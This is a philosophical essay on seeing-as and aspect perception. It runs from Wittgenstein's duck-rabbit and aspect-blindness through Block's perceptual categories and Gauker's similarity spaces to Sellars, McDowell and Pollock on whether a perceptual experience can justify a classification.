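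Some aspects take more learning to see than others. Only someone familiar with the shape of rabbits can see the duck-rabbit as a rabbit. Wittgenstein contrasts it with the "double cross", an octagon divided into eight alternately black and white triangles, which people can see as a black cross on white or a white cross on black. He thinks a child who could not yet talk might report these aspects by pointing to a black cross and a white cross in turn. The fallen triangle also requires imagination. Dinishak adds that the technique is often more like a knack than like addition, where everyone who has learned the method gets the same result. Someone who hears a melody as exuberant may only be able to give hints to a listener who doesn't.

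A birdwatcher has to know what goldfinches look like to see a bird as a goldfinch, just as a viewer has to know what ducks look like to see the duck-rabbit as a duck. Whether she also needs the concept of a goldfinch is a separate question.

### Aspect-blindness

Wittgenstein asks whether there could be people who were unable to see something as something, a defect he calls "aspect-blindness", and what they would lack. An aspect-blind man could pick out the double cross as a figure that contains a black cross, but he would never exclaim "Now it's a black cross on a white ground!" He could recognise that a line drawing represents a cube and use it as a working drawing, but he would never see it jump from one aspect to the other. Wittgenstein compares the condition to lacking a musical ear and expects that such a man would have an altogether different relationship to pictures from ours.

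Wittgenstein leaves some details of aspect-blindness open, including whether an aspect-blind man would be blind to the likeness between two faces. Dinishak therefore distinguishes two forms. People with the first could see both the duck and the rabbit, but would never experience the change from one to the other. People with the second would never have an aspect dawn on them at all, so they would never go from seeing splotches to seeing the Dalmatian. Neither form involves perceiving anything inaccurately.

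The idea mattered to Wittgenstein mainly because of a parallel with language. *What does ‘Experiencing Meaning’ Mean?* notes that he turns immediately from aspect-blindness to the experience of a word's meaning. When we repeat a word ten times, it can seem to become a mere sound, and he asks what someone would be missing if this never happened to them.

Aspect-blindness was a thought experiment, but people do differ in how they see ambiguous figures. Dinishak cites studies in which bilingual children were better than other children at switching between aspects, and others in which autistic people seemed to switch at different rates from non-autistic people. Baz says that many autistic people cannot bring about the switch themselves. A difference in rates would not support so strong a claim, and Dinishak reports that researchers disagree on how to explain the differences.

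Wittgenstein says that an aspect-blind man ought to be able to obey the order "Bring me something that looks like this". An aspect-blind birdwatcher could then sort goldfinches from buntings as well as anyone. If so, we cannot infer from a correct label that an aspect ever dawned on the person or image classifier that produced it.

### Is all recognition seeing-as?

Several philosophers have thought that the birdwatcher who recognises a goldfinch at once, in good light and without surprise, sees it as a goldfinch. P. F. Strawson argued in "Imagination and Perception" (1971) that the sudden change of aspect only makes vivid a general feature of perception. To see a silent, motionless dog as a dog, he suggested, is to see it as something that could move and bark, even if we form no image of it doing so. He held that our past and possible perceptions of dogs are somehow alive in the present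 one, and he credited this to the imagination. His proposal at least addresses how absent things can affect the way a present thing looks. Brown (2018) defends the related thesis that imagination infuses most or all perceptual experience, while admitting that this view is not popular.

Norwood Russell Hanson applied the idea to science in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). He imagined the astronomers Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe watching the dawn together. Tycho thinks the sun moves around the earth, and Kepler thinks the earth turns. The same light reaches their eyes, and they could draw the same picture, but Hanson held that in an important sense they do not see the same thing, because Tycho sees the sun rise and Kepler sees the horizon drop away from it. Hanson thought seeing-as helps us understand perception in general, though he did not claim that all seeing is seeing-as.

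Hanson's example is less convincing than the duck-rabbit. Kepler knew that the earth moves, which Tycho denied, but we would need further evidence that the dawn looked different to him. He may have been like the man who reads the silhouette as a blueprint. Most people today agree with Kepler that the earth moves, and they still see the sun come up.

Stephen Mulhall developed the broad reading most fully, in *On Being in the World* (1990). On this reading, as Baz summarises it, Wittgenstein was interested in the dawning of aspects because it reveals that we perceive aspects continuously, and that this is how we normally relate to things. Wittgenstein's text offers some support for this, since he uses the phrase "continuous seeing" and allows that a bystander could describe the woman who has never noticed the duck as seeing the drawing as a rabbit.

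Baz argues that aspects can only dawn. His best-known evidence is Wittgenstein's remark that it would make no sense for someone at the table to say "Now I am seeing this as a knife and fork", because nobody "takes" the cutlery at a meal for cutlery. Wittgenstein also says that one cannot try to see a conventional picture of a lion as a lion. If seeing-as is something a person can try to do, then these cases are not examples of it.

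A defender of the broad reading can reply that the remark is only about what the diner can sensibly say, and that something can be true but too obvious to say. The woman who knows only the rabbit would not say "Now I am seeing it as a rabbit" either, yet a bystander can still say that she is seeing it as a rabbit. But the bystander has a reason to put it that way, because he knows the picture can also be seen as a duck. There is normally no such alternative with a real knife and fork.

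Baz also argues, independently of the cutlery example, that ordinary perception is indeterminate throughout, and that when an aspect dawns, we briefly make part of it more definite. If someone asks which way the letter F is facing, it may strike us that it faces right. It does not follow that we see every F as facing right or left, and most of the time we see an F as facing neither way. The argument is persuasive about the direction of an F but less so about kinds of things, since a reader who glances at an F normally sees which letter it is.

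Some writers take positions in between. Scotto (2019), in *Meaning is a physiognomy*, treats the perception of faces as the basic case of aspect perception and agrees with Mulhall that it is not confined to special occasions, but does not claim that all seeing is continuous aspect-seeing. Rubio Marco (2024) complains that the focus on the duck-rabbit has obscured how far the notion of an aspect extends beyond ambiguous figures. Baz would agree in part, since we can see a likeness between two faces without an ambiguous figure. Alloa disputes the philosopher John Searle's view that all seeing is seeing that something is so. He points out that we often see a thing at the edge of vision, or in the first moment of an encounter, without being able to tell what it is. Such simple seeing is not seeing-as on any reading, so the broad reading is plausible only for recognition.

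Wittgenstein offers a way to separate what each side gets right. We regard a portrait on the wall as the person it depicts, and he is willing to say that we do so whenever we see it. He calls this "regarding-as" and asks whether we also need a concept of seeing-as that applies only while we are concerned with the picture as the thing depicted. The broad reading describes the lasting attitude well, and Baz describes the passing experience.

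The choice of reading affects how we can describe everyday classification. On the broad reading, a birdwatcher who recognises a goldfinch sees it as one, and every such classification involves an aspect. On Baz's reading, she simply sees a goldfinch, or sees that it is one, and an aspect is involved only when something strikes her, such as the clown. We can still say that she sees the bird as a goldfinch if we mean only what a bystander could say of her, that it looks to her like a goldfinch. But it would be a mistake to assume that her recognition has the other features of seeing the duck-rabbit. She cannot switch it off, she need not notice it happening, and unlike someone who sees a cloud as a camel, she is making a claim that may be false.

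### A change of attention?

Bence Nanay explains the switch from duck to rabbit as a shift in the viewer's attention to different properties of the same figure. This fits much of what Wittgenstein observed. The figure has all of its properties throughout, so it does not have to change. We can direct our attention to some extent, and we can ask other people to direct theirs, which would explain why aspects are subject to the will. Attention also wanders, so we would expect an aspect to last only while we are occupied with the object in a particular way.

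The account works well for the double cross, where the viewer can attend first to the black triangles and then to the white ones. It is harder to say which properties she attends to in the duck-rabbit. If they are properties of shape, such as the small notch at the back of the duck's head that serves as the rabbit's mouth, she could attend to the notch and still see a duck with a dent in its head. If the property is looking like a rabbit, attending to it seems to be the very experience we wanted to explain. Wittgenstein says that we can report the aspects of the double cross by pointing to parts of it, but that we cannot do the same for the duck and the rabbit.

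Nanay could accept the second option and say that he is describing what a change of aspect consists in, not what causes it. That description would be useful, but it would not explain why the figure looks like a rabbit at one moment and a duck at the next.

### The portrait painter and the machine

Vrahimis (2022), in *Portraits, Facial Perception, and Aspect-Seeing*, uses Wittgenstein's ideas to compare a portrait painter with a machine that can simulate the neurophysiology of face perception. We can see a sitter's face in two ways, as a series of shapes and colours or as a face with an expression. Vrahimis argues that making a portrait involves the ability to see the face in both ways, which the painter has and the machine lacks.

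Most of us can see the expression on a face without being able to say what shapes produce it. *The Face of the Work of Art* quotes Wittgenstein's remark that we describe a face immediately as sad or bored, even when we cannot describe its features in any other way. We can also see the shapes but miss part of the expression. Wittgenstein notes that when a drawing of a face is upside down, we may still see that it is smiling but not what kind of smile it is, even though the drawing remains an exact likeness. A painter needs to move between expression and shapes, for instance when she sees that the portrait looks sterner than the sitter and finds that one eyebrow is too low.

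But the argument may exclude only the machine that Vrahimis describes. Suppose first that this machine falls short because it merely simulates what goes on in the brain. Wittgenstein's example of the eye movements supports this, since a physiological account does not by itself settle whether someone sees an aspect. But a complete description of the painter's brain would not settle whether she sees the expression either. We say that she sees it because of what she can do, such as imitate the smile, correct the eyebrow and explain to a pupil what is wrong with his version. So the example shows only that simulating the physiology is not enough. A different machine might be able to do all these things, and the argument gives no reason to think that it couldn't. Someone could insist that it would still not really see the expression, but would need a further argument about what machines can experience.

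Vrahimis grants that the difference is harder to find in the finished pictures alone. He therefore separates a portrait's accuracy from how well it communicates the artist's reflection on meeting the sitter in person. He says artificial intelligence can mimic this reflection but cannot exactly reproduce it.

This second point is broader, because it would apply to any machine that has no experience of the sitter to reflect on. But whether all machines are like that is disputed, and comparing portraits cannot settle it. The claim is also weaker than it looks because of the word "exactly". If the reflection has to be on this artist's own meeting with the sitter, then another painter who copied the portrait could not exactly reproduce it either, and nobody would conclude that the second painter cannot see faces.

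## Whether seeing-as requires concepts

Seeing a bird as a goldfinch may require the concept of a goldfinch, not just knowledge of what goldfinches look like. Similarly, when a man sees the front of a car as a face, vision itself may supply the category "face", or it may supply only shapes and colours, to which he then applies his concept of a face. A third possibility is that the concept operates within vision, so that it is already part of what he sees.

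A concept here is a mental representation that a person can use in thought and inference as well as in perception. Someone who sees a car as a face and has the concept of a face can reason that faces have mouths and look for one on the car. If "face" is only a category in his visual system, he can't reason from it, though it may still cause him to say "It looks like a face" and so be an explanatory reason for what he says.

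The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that all seeing is conceptual. His compatriot Ned Block, in *Seeing-As in the Light of Vision Science* (2014), sets out the argument like this:

1. Nobody sees anything without seeing it as something.
2. Nobody sees a thing as something without conceptualising it.
3. Nobody conceptualises anything without concepts.
4. So all seeing involves concepts.

Block rejects the second premise. Fodor defended it by appealing to perceptual constancy, such as the way a white wall still looks white while the light fades. He thought the visual system must infer the wall's colour, and that inferring anything requires concepts. Block replies that "inference" here is only a metaphor for a computation whose success depends on facts about the world. Like Dretske, he also appeals to animals, arguing that insects see colours and that we have no good reason to credit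 them with conceptual thought. The first premise is doubtful too, because simple seeing need not be seeing-as.

### Categories that belong to vision

Block takes his framework from Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). On Burge's view, one element of a perception picks out an individual, and another, the "perceptual attributive", represents a property of it. Together they have the form "that F". The phrase "that circle" and the sentence "That is a circle" are correct in the same circumstances, but only the sentence can be denied or used as a premise.

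In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, Block (2023) develops this into an account of how perception differs from thought. He holds that perception is by nature non-propositional, like the phrase "that circle", and non-conceptual, because its elements do not function in reasoning. He also holds that it is iconic, meaning roughly that it represents things as a map or picture does, with differences in the representation mirroring differences in what it represents.

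But Block thinks that perception has categories of its own. The wavelengths in a rainbow change smoothly, yet we see bands, and two points in the red band look slightly different in shade but both look red. When the man sees the car as a face, his vision may attribute only certain shapes to the car, or it may attribute the property of being a face. He may also judge that the car looks like a face. Block thinks that only this judgment involves a concept, and that it is not part of perception.

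Vision probably has few such categories. Burge doubts that it has one for teacups, and Block agrees. Learning to recognise pine trees seems to change how they look, which some philosophers take as evidence that we come to see them as pines. Block answers that increased sensitivity to familiar outlines could explain the change. Presumably he could say the same about goldfinches. So even if he is right about perception, the birdwatcher may see only colours and shapes and rely on a concept to classify the bird as a goldfinch. Block's evidence mostly concerns more basic categories, such as faces, colours and number.

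### Adaptation and rivalry

Block relies most on adaptation to find out whether a category belongs to vision or to judgment. In adaptation, perceiving one thing changes how we perceive the next. If you stare at a waterfall and then look at the rocks beside it, they seem to drift upwards, because staring has made you less sensitive to downward motion. Similarly, after you stare at a fearful face for a minute, a face halfway between fear and anger looks angry.

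That might be an effect of the lines and curves in the pictures rather than the expressions. Susilo, McKone and Edwards (2010) designed an experiment to separate the effects of simple shapes from those specific to faces. They varied the distance between the eyes and the mouth in pictures of faces, and stretched the letter T to match. Viewers stared at a face or a T for four seconds and then judged whether another face or T was longer or shorter. Staring at a long shape makes the next one look shorter, which is called an aftereffect. If we saw faces only as arrangements of simple shapes, a long T should affect a face as much as a long face does. This was nearly true when all the pictures were upside down, with only 8 per cent of the aftereffect specific to faces, but the figure was 55 per cent when they were upright. An upside-down face has the same proportions as an upright one, so stretching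 alone cannot explain the difference.

The experiment is good evidence that vision processes upright faces in a special way, but it does not show that vision represents the category "face" itself rather than the length of this particular face. Chang and Tsao's (2017) study of monkeys raises the same problem. They could describe how cells in face-sensitive areas of the brain responded by giving each face a position on 50 dimensions. The philosopher Christopher Hill concludes that vision can tell kinds of things apart without representing them as members of kinds. Block replies that the dimensions are not simple properties like lines and textures, because the researchers built them partly from markers placed by hand on the eyes, hairline and other features. His reply answers the claim that vision registers only simple properties, but it does not show that vision represents a category, since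 a position among possible faces is not a category.

There is better evidence that adaptation belongs to perception and not to judgment. Block describes an experiment in which viewers saw a tilted grid for four seconds, reported its tilt, and then reported the tilt of a second, ambiguous grid. Their first report biased the second towards the same answer, but the first grid's actual tilt biased the second report away from that tilt, whatever they had reported. The adaptation therefore depended on the grid's actual tilt and not on their judgment of it.

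Block's other main mark of perception is rivalry. If one eye is shown a picture of a face and the other a picture of a house, the viewer sees a face, then a house, then a face again, with only brief mixtures in between. How long one picture lasts does not predict how long the next will. Ambiguous pictures such as the duck-rabbit also alternate. This does not seem to be just a change of judgment, because the afterimage of an ambiguous cube reverses too, and it would be odd to keep changing one's mind about an unchanging afterimage. Fruit flies also show rivalry. When experimenters tethered flies and showed each eye stripes moving in a different direction, the flies tried to turn first one way and then the other. In thought, by contrast, we can hold a mixture of two views.

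Ian Phillips and Chaz Firestone have questioned whether adaptation is a mark of perception, and Grace Helton suggests that it can occur in thought. Thinking about large houses, for example, might make us regard a normal house as small. In one study, people rating videotaped job interviews gave an average candidate lower ratings after two strong ones. Block points out that this effect was largest for average candidates, which does not fit the usual patterns of perceptual adaptation. Still, the study shows that a contrast with what came before is not enough to identify perception.

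Location is a more reliable sign that an effect is perceptual. In another experiment, people tapped a finger quickly and then saw a cloud of dots as less numerous than it was, but only if the dots were on the side where they had tapped. A general change in their standards of judgment would have affected both sides. Adaptation and rivalry help to separate perception from later judgment, but they cannot settle whether seeing-as requires concepts, because someone who thinks that concepts work inside perception can accept all of these results. To show that seeing-as does not require concepts, Block needs a category that occurs in perception without the corresponding concept.

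### Infants and colour

He finds his main example in infants, who apparently see colour categories months before they can think about colours. His argument runs as follows:

1. From the age of about four to six months, infants represent colour categories in perception.
2. Between six and eleven months, they normally do not use colour concepts.
3. If perceiving a colour category required a concept of it, they would use the concept whenever they perceived the category.
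4. So perceiving a colour category does not require a concept of it.

Block bases the first premise on experiments by Anna Franklin and her colleagues. Infants look at a coloured patch sooner when the background belongs to a different colour category than when it is another shade of the same colour, even if the patch differs from both backgrounds by the same amount on an independent measure. Infants who have grown bored with one colour also look longer at a new one if it belongs to a different category.

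For the second premise, he cites studies of what surprises infants. Teresa Wilcox (1999) showed them an object passing behind a screen too narrow to hide two objects. At seven and a half months, they looked longer if a ball went behind the screen and a box came out, but not if a red ball went behind it and a green ball came out. They reacted to the colour change only at eleven and a half months. Tremoulet and colleagues (2000) found that twelve-month-olds were surprised when an object hidden behind a screen turned out to have the wrong shape, but not when it had the wrong colour.

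Philosophers have long argued that we can distinguish far more shades than we have concepts for, which suggests that we see shades without concepts of them. A conceptualist can accept this and say that only categories such as "blue" require concepts. Block's argument is about these categories, so if it works, it refutes even this modest conceptualism.

*Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts* argues that it fails at two stages. The first premise may be false, because vision can be sensitive to the boundary between blue and green without representing either category. It may only be biased towards certain central shades, which act like magnets. Suppose we number the shades between blue and green from 0 to 10, with a central blue at 2, a central green at 8 and the boundary at 5. If vision moves each shade a fifth of the way towards the nearer centre, three evenly spaced shades shift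 like this:

| Actual shade | Nearer centre | Shade as seen |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2 (blue) | 3.2 |
| 4.5 | 2 (blue) | 4.0 |
| 5.5 | 8 (green) | 6.0 |

The two blues now look only 0.8 apart, while the pair on either side of the boundary look 2.0 apart. An infant would therefore notice the second difference sooner, although nothing in this process represents "blue" as such. In one study, adults who matched a coloured square on a colour wheel erred towards the central shades, even with the square in view. Explicit categories could also explain those results, so they do not prove that the magnets exist, but Block needs evidence that rules the magnets out.

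The objection to the second premise is that infants may notice a colour change without finding it important. They may be used to an object's colour looking different in the shade. Zsuzsa Kaldy and Erik Blaser (2009) first found colour and shape differences that drew the attention of nine-month-olds equally. They then hid an object behind a screen for two seconds and revealed either the same object or one that had changed in colour or shape. The infants looked longer after either change, and their surprise at the colour changes lasted longer. Even seven-month-olds reacted to the colour change in Wilcox's own task after they had seen a red container used for pouring salt and a green one used for pounding a peg. Block replies that this training may have led them to notice colour for the first time, but the nine-month-olds had no such training.

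This second objection seems stronger. Block could say that the nine-month-olds remembered the colours without using concepts, because an expectation need not involve reasoning. But then the same could be true of their expectations about shape, and the contrast between shape and colour would no longer support his argument. He would still have evidence from adults. He describes a former car-paint expert who, after a stroke, could hardly name the colours he saw, although his perception of them was largely intact. The man worked out that a sample was red by reasoning that it was the colour of blood. If seeing red had given him a usable concept of red, he should not have needed to think of blood. But he still knew that flamingos are pink, so he may have kept his colour concepts and lost the connection between seeing colours and naming them.

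### Concepts inside perception

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum thinks that perception itself uses concepts to categorise things. He appeals to the speed of recognition. According to *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts*, people can identify the basic category of an object, such as "dog", from a picture that appears for only 13 milliseconds before another image masks it, which leaves little time for a separate act of thought. His view would also explain how we can reason immediately about what we see, since thought would not have to translate what perception delivers into concepts.

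The speed is better evidence that categorisation is part of perception than that it involves concepts, because a category of Block's kind could be just as fast. The point about translation counts more directly against Block, who has to explain how the visual category "face" reliably leads to the concept of a face. But a translation may be quick and easy if people have practised it since infancy. (John McDowell's reasons for thinking that all perception is conceptual are different, and concern how experience can justify belief.)

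Steven Gross and others doubt that Block can combine perceptual categories with iconic perception. The sentence "The grass is green" represents the grass as green without specifying a shade. A colour photograph cannot do that, because any part that shows the grass is green also shows a particular shade. If perception is like a photograph, it is hard to see how it could represent green, or a face, and nothing more specific. Block might compare perception to a map that mirrors the layout of the land but shows the height of each place only as one of five coloured bands. A critic can reply that the colours work like words, since we need a key to read them.

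### Seeing-as by similarity

Seeing-as may not require category representations. Gauker (2017) begins *Three Kinds of Nonconceptual Seeing-as* by asking which concepts a perception could contain. He sees no way to decide whether your perception of a wooden Windsor chair represents a chair, a Windsor chair or a piece of furniture. He also does not think that perceptions contain only the most specific concepts, because two different browns can look exactly alike on different backgrounds, which leaves no reason to say that perception represents one rather than the other.

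Gauker proposes that a perception is a mark in a "perceptual similarity space". The dimensions of this space correspond to properties that we can perceive, such as colour, size or jerkiness of movement, and the closer together two marks are, the more alike the things look. The mark for an object is accurate to the extent that it corresponds to the properties the object really has. Marks in this space account for three kinds of seeing-as:

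- Ambiguity resolution: a sketchy drawing leaves us some choice about where to put its mark. To see it as a duck is to put the mark nearer to those that ducks have left.
- Heightened discrimination: someone who has studied many leaves can place a new leaf more precisely, because the earlier marks serve as landmarks.
- Dimension addition: a very familiar thing, such as the family dog, can become a standard of comparison and so add a dimension to the space.

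Adding a dimension can change how alike things look. Suppose a woman sees three unfamiliar birds, which score (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1.73) on two dimensions. Call them A, B and C. Each pair is 2 units apart, so no two birds look more alike than any others. Then she keeps a canary for many years, and difference from the canary becomes a third dimension, on which A and B both score 1 and C scores 3. By Pythagoras's theorem, C is now √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83, units from both A and B, while A and B are still 2 units apart.

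| Pair | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 2 |
| A and C | 2 | 2.83 |
| B and C | 2 | 2.83 |

A and B now look more like each other than either looks like C, though the birds have not changed and she has not applied a concept to them. She may not be able to say why A and B look alike.

Gauker argues that we don't need concepts to resolve ambiguity either, using a drawing that we can see as a box with a tapering hole through it or as a tube rising from a base. Few of us have a general concept of either kind of object, yet we can see the drawing both ways. The example works well against the claim that seeing something as a certain kind of object requires already having a concept of that kind. A conceptualist could still say that we use simpler concepts, such as "hole" and "tube".

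Gauker's question about the chair is also a problem for his own account. A mark near those of ducks is also near those of geese, and it lies in a larger region that contains all birds. If seeing-as is only a matter of nearness, it is hard to say whether someone sees the drawing as a duck, as a waterbird or as a bird. Gauker could accept that there is often no answer. His account also needs something more to explain why the duck-rabbit jumps between two positions instead of settling halfway. He presents the account as a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by asking people whether one thing looks more like a second than like a third, then trying to build a consistent space from the answers.

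### A network's similarity space

An image classifier has something much like Gauker's space. We can treat the numbers that a photograph produces in a hidden layer as a point, and photographs that the network processes in similar ways lie close together. Gauker would not call such a point a concept, since he thinks that even a thermometer's reading does not classify anything, whatever a connected machine does with it. But his account also requires a standard of accuracy, which for people is the way of recording marks that is biologically normal for the species. A network has no species, and if we used its training as the standard instead, the system that learned to associate wolves with snow would be working normally when it placed a husky photographed in snow among the wolves, so we could not say that it had misplaced the dog.

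For Block, the label "goldfinch" could at most resemble a perceptual category. An ordinary classifier shows no adaptation, because it gives the same photograph the same scores whatever it processed before, and no rivalry, because it divides the scores between two labels instead of alternating between them. But Block treats adaptation and rivalry as signs of perception, not as part of what perception is, so their absence does not prove that the network lacks it. He would also want to know whether the network's internal states are iconic. Gross's contrast is easier to apply. The label indicates a goldfinch and nothing more specific, whereas a hidden layer may be sensitive to the difference between goldfinches and buntings without representing either category.

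A conceptualist would count a system's label as a concept only if the system can also use the representation that produces the label to make inferences. A classifier that only outputs scores makes no inferences about goldfinches, so its label would not count as a concept, however accurately it sorts the birds.

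## Whether an experience can justify a classification

Suppose the birdwatcher has a good view of a goldfinch and identifies it by how it looks to her. If someone asks what justifies her, she will probably answer that she can see it. The red face and the yellow wing bar are reasons to think it is a goldfinch, but she may have formed no belief about either. In that case she has only her visual experience to rely on, and it is not obvious that an experience can support a belief.

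### Sellars's dilemma

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars attacked the idea of "the given". This is, roughly, something that we get directly from perception and that can support the rest of our knowledge without depending on any of it. He first criticised philosophers who held that we directly sense items such as patches of colour. On their view, the birdwatcher senses a red patch when she looks at the goldfinch's face, and her knowledge of the bird starts from there.

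Sellars objects that people know facts, for example that a patch is red, whereas the patch itself is a particular thing. If the birdwatcher merely senses the patch, she does not yet know anything. If her sensing is already knowledge that the patch is red, then she has classified it, and we can ask how she became able to do so. Sellars presents the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true:

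- A: Sensing a red patch entails knowing, without inference, that it is red.
- B: Nobody has to learn to sense a red patch.
- C: People have to learn to know facts such as that something is red.

Three claims cannot all be true: (A) anyone who senses a red patch knows that it is red, (B) the ability to sense is not learned, and (C) the ability to know that something is red is learned. If A and B are true, a newborn who senses a red patch knows that it is red, so C is false. But most empiricists accept C, because they think that classifying things requires concepts and that we acquire concepts by learning. If we give up B, "sensing" can no longer mean having sensations in the ordinary sense, since nobody learns to feel an itch. Giving up A seems to be the least damaging option, but sensing is then not a form of knowledge, even if we could not know anything about colours without it.

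Philosophers now often discuss a more general version of the dilemma, which covers all experiences:

1. An experience either has conceptual content, such as that the bird is a goldfinch, or has none.
2. If it has none, it cannot be a reason for a belief, because it does not present anything as being so.
3. If it has such content, it can be mistaken, as a belief can, and so it needs support of its own.
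4. Either way, an experience cannot justify a belief without help.

### The space of reasons

Sellars accepted that observation can give us knowledge. He held that when we call a state knowledge, we are placing it in "the logical space of reasons", the space of "justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than describing it as a scientist might. To say that the birdwatcher knows the bird is a goldfinch is to say that she is entitled to call it one. John McDowell, in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, adds that we understand beliefs, desires and intentional actions in the same kind of way, by seeing how they make sense in light of a person's reasons. This is quite unlike showing that a stone fell in accordance with a law of nature.

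Sellars makes his most demanding claim in the eighth part of the essay, *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?* Suppose someone tends to say "This is green" when she looks at a green thing in good light. Sellars argues that this tendency isn't enough for knowledge, because it only makes her reports like thermometer readings. Her report has authority because other people can infer from it that something green is there, but Sellars says she must also recognise this authority. She therefore has to know that her reports are reliable signs of green things in the right conditions.

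She therefore needs to know which conditions are right. In the earlier example, the birdwatcher took a young goldfinch's face to be red because the evening sun made it look red. For Sellars, someone who did not know that light can affect how colours look would not have the concept of red, however often she said "red" at the right moment.

This seems to lead to a regress. The birdwatcher would have to learn from past observations that her reports are reliable, but those observations would count as knowledge only if she already knew that she was reliable. Sellars answers that she can now remember the earlier facts and cite them as evidence, even if she did not know them at the time. As a child she said "green" in front of many green things out of mere habit, and later came to understand what she had been doing. McDowell thinks this answer is unnecessary, because confidence in one's own reliability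 does not need to rest on such evidence.

Sellars's demand does not turn observation into inference, although Robert Brandom has argued that it would. McDowell points out that Sellars distinguishes two ways one piece of knowledge can depend on another. If I say "This is a good light for telling colours", I help to show that I am entitled to call something green, but I have not inferred the thing's colour from the light. This convincingly defends the claim that the birdwatcher just sees what the bird is. It does not make the demand easier to meet, however. A small child who reliably picks out green things would still not know, in Sellars's sense, that they are green.

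### McDowell's answer

McDowell accepts that an experience without conceptual content could not be a reason. In *Mind and World* (1994) he argued that human experience always has such content, because seeing draws on the same concepts as judgment. When the goldfinch's face looks red to the birdwatcher, her experience involves the concept of red. But she has not judged anything, since the face looks red to her whether she likes it or not, and she can still refuse to believe that it is red. McDowell can therefore deny that the experience needs support as a judgment does.

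McDowell originally assumed that an experience has the same kind of content as a judgment, and that this content includes everything the experience lets us know without inference. He gave up both assumptions in *Avoiding the Myth of the Given* (2008). Browning (2019), in *McDowell and the Contents of Intuition*, attributes the change to criticisms, especially those of Charles Travis, and explains that McDowell now distinguishes the "intuitional" content of experience from the "discursive" content of judgment. On the revised view, when a birdwatcher sees a goldfinch, her experience need not include the concept of a goldfinch. It may present only the bird with its colours and shape, and her ability to recognise goldfinches then lets her know what it is.

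*Two Versions of the Conceptual Content of Experience* (2019) argues for going back to McDowell's first version. The revision makes his view more believable, since it no longer puts every kind of bird that someone can recognise into her experience. But it also weakens his answer to the dilemma in the cases that matter here. If the experience presents only colours and a shape, we still need to know what entitles the birdwatcher to classify the bird as a goldfinch.

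The best-known objection to McDowell's view is that infants and animals such as cats see things but cannot reflect on reasons. Dretske's continuity argument also appeals to such animals. Breed (2020), in *Perception and Inference*, sets out Burge's version of the objection. Burge argues that the visual systems of many animals use the pattern of light at the eye to work out what in the surroundings probably caused it. As a result, the animal represents its surroundings, correctly or incorrectly, as being a certain way. If this is enough for perception, perception does not require the sophisticated abilities McDowell has in mind.

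McDowell grants that animals are aware of things and respond to what are in fact reasons, as when one flees from a predator. But he thinks an animal does not respond to the danger *as* a reason, because it cannot step back and ask whether it should run, an ability he thinks depends on language. He is willing to say that animals have a kind of knowledge, and he regards reserving the word "conceptual" for creatures with language as a choice of terminology.

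Breed replies that even if Burge is right about cats, an adult's perceptual states have to fit with her beliefs and be able to serve as reasons for them, or they would belong only to her visual system and not to her. This is plausible, but a simpler possibility remains, which is that adults and cats see in the same way and adults differ only in what they can do with what they see. McDowell would have to show that an experience of the kind cats have could not give an adult a reason, so he cannot rely only on the fact that adults have concepts.

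### Direct realism and the cataract patient

John Pollock and Iris Oved, in *Vision, Knowledge, And The Mystery Link*, do not think that an experience has to resemble a belief in order to support one. They reject an assumption that they find in most older theories, namely that only a person's beliefs can affect whether she is justified in believing something. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Perceptual beliefs are the first beliefs we form in response to what we see, so we do not infer them from other beliefs.
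2. If only beliefs could affect justification, perceptual beliefs would have to justify themselves.
3. But someone wearing a blindfold can believe out of wishful thinking that there is a red apple in front of her, and her belief is then unjustified.
4. So the same belief does not justify itself when she holds it because she sees the apple. Her visual experience justifies it.

They call their view direct realism, because our first beliefs are about apples and tables and not about how apples and tables look. Its central principle, slightly reworded, is:

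If a subject S believes a proposition P because it appears to S as if P, then S is defeasibly justified in believing P, as long as P is of an appropriate kind.

"Defeasibly" means that further information can take the justification away. If the birdwatcher learns that the evening sun is reddening everything in view, she is no longer justified in believing that the bird's face is red.

Pollock had defended (DR) for decades, usually with the example that if something looks red to you, you are defeasibly justified in believing that it is red. Then he had a cataract operation on his right eye, and afterwards everything looked blue through it. The surgeon told him this was normal. The lens turns yellow with age, so slowly that nobody notices, and the operation suddenly removes this yellow filter. Just after surgery, white things look blue to the patient and red things look purple. Some time after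 Pollock had the operation on his second eye, everything seemed normal again.

Pollock and Oved argue that colours must look different to people as their lenses yellow with age, because people with yellowed lenses cannot distinguish blues from purples as finely as before. They therefore reject the suggestion that the brain corrects for the yellowing and keeps colours looking the same throughout life. Colours also look different in brighter light or against another background, and people with normal colour vision disagree about which green is neither bluish nor yellowish.

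It follows that red things have no single look shared by all people at all times. If the colour principle depended on such a look, we would usually conclude from it that red things are not red. We could not discover the mistake, because whatever else we know about which things are red would ultimately rest on the same principle.

### Learned detectors

Pollock and Oved keep (DR) but change what it means for something to appear to be so. They first argue that by the time we are aware of the visual image, the visual system has already divided it into objects and represented some of their properties and relations, such as movement, convexity and being to the left of something, so the image is not just an array of coloured dots. We can form a thought by reusing these representations, which they call "direct encoding". If the birdwatcher's image represents the bird as above a branch, she can think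 "That is above that" without first thinking about her image.

Direct encoding does not work for kinds of things. A cat may be curled up asleep or chasing a bird, and it may have long or short hair, so there is no single look that the visual system could use to represent cats. The way cats look is not part of the concept either. If a virus made every cat go bald, someone who had been away might fail to recognise one, but she could still think about cats and learn what had happened to them.

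They suggest instead that experience trains a "cat-detector" in us, much as training enables an artificial neural network to tell the outlines of cats from those of dogs. They claim only that the brain can pick up statistical regularities in a similar way, not that it contains such networks. A detector can respond to the visual image, to sounds such as purring and to beliefs about the situation. It produces the thought "That is a cat" directly, without an inference from a belief about how the animal looks. Usually we could not make that inference, because we do not know exactly which features we are responding to.

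The repaired (DR) therefore covers two cases. It appears to someone as if P either when she can directly encode part of her visual image as the thought that P, or when the image triggers her detector for P. Colours, cats and goldfinches fall under the second case. Two birdwatchers may have learned different detectors, and each is defeasibly justified in the classifications her own detectors produce.

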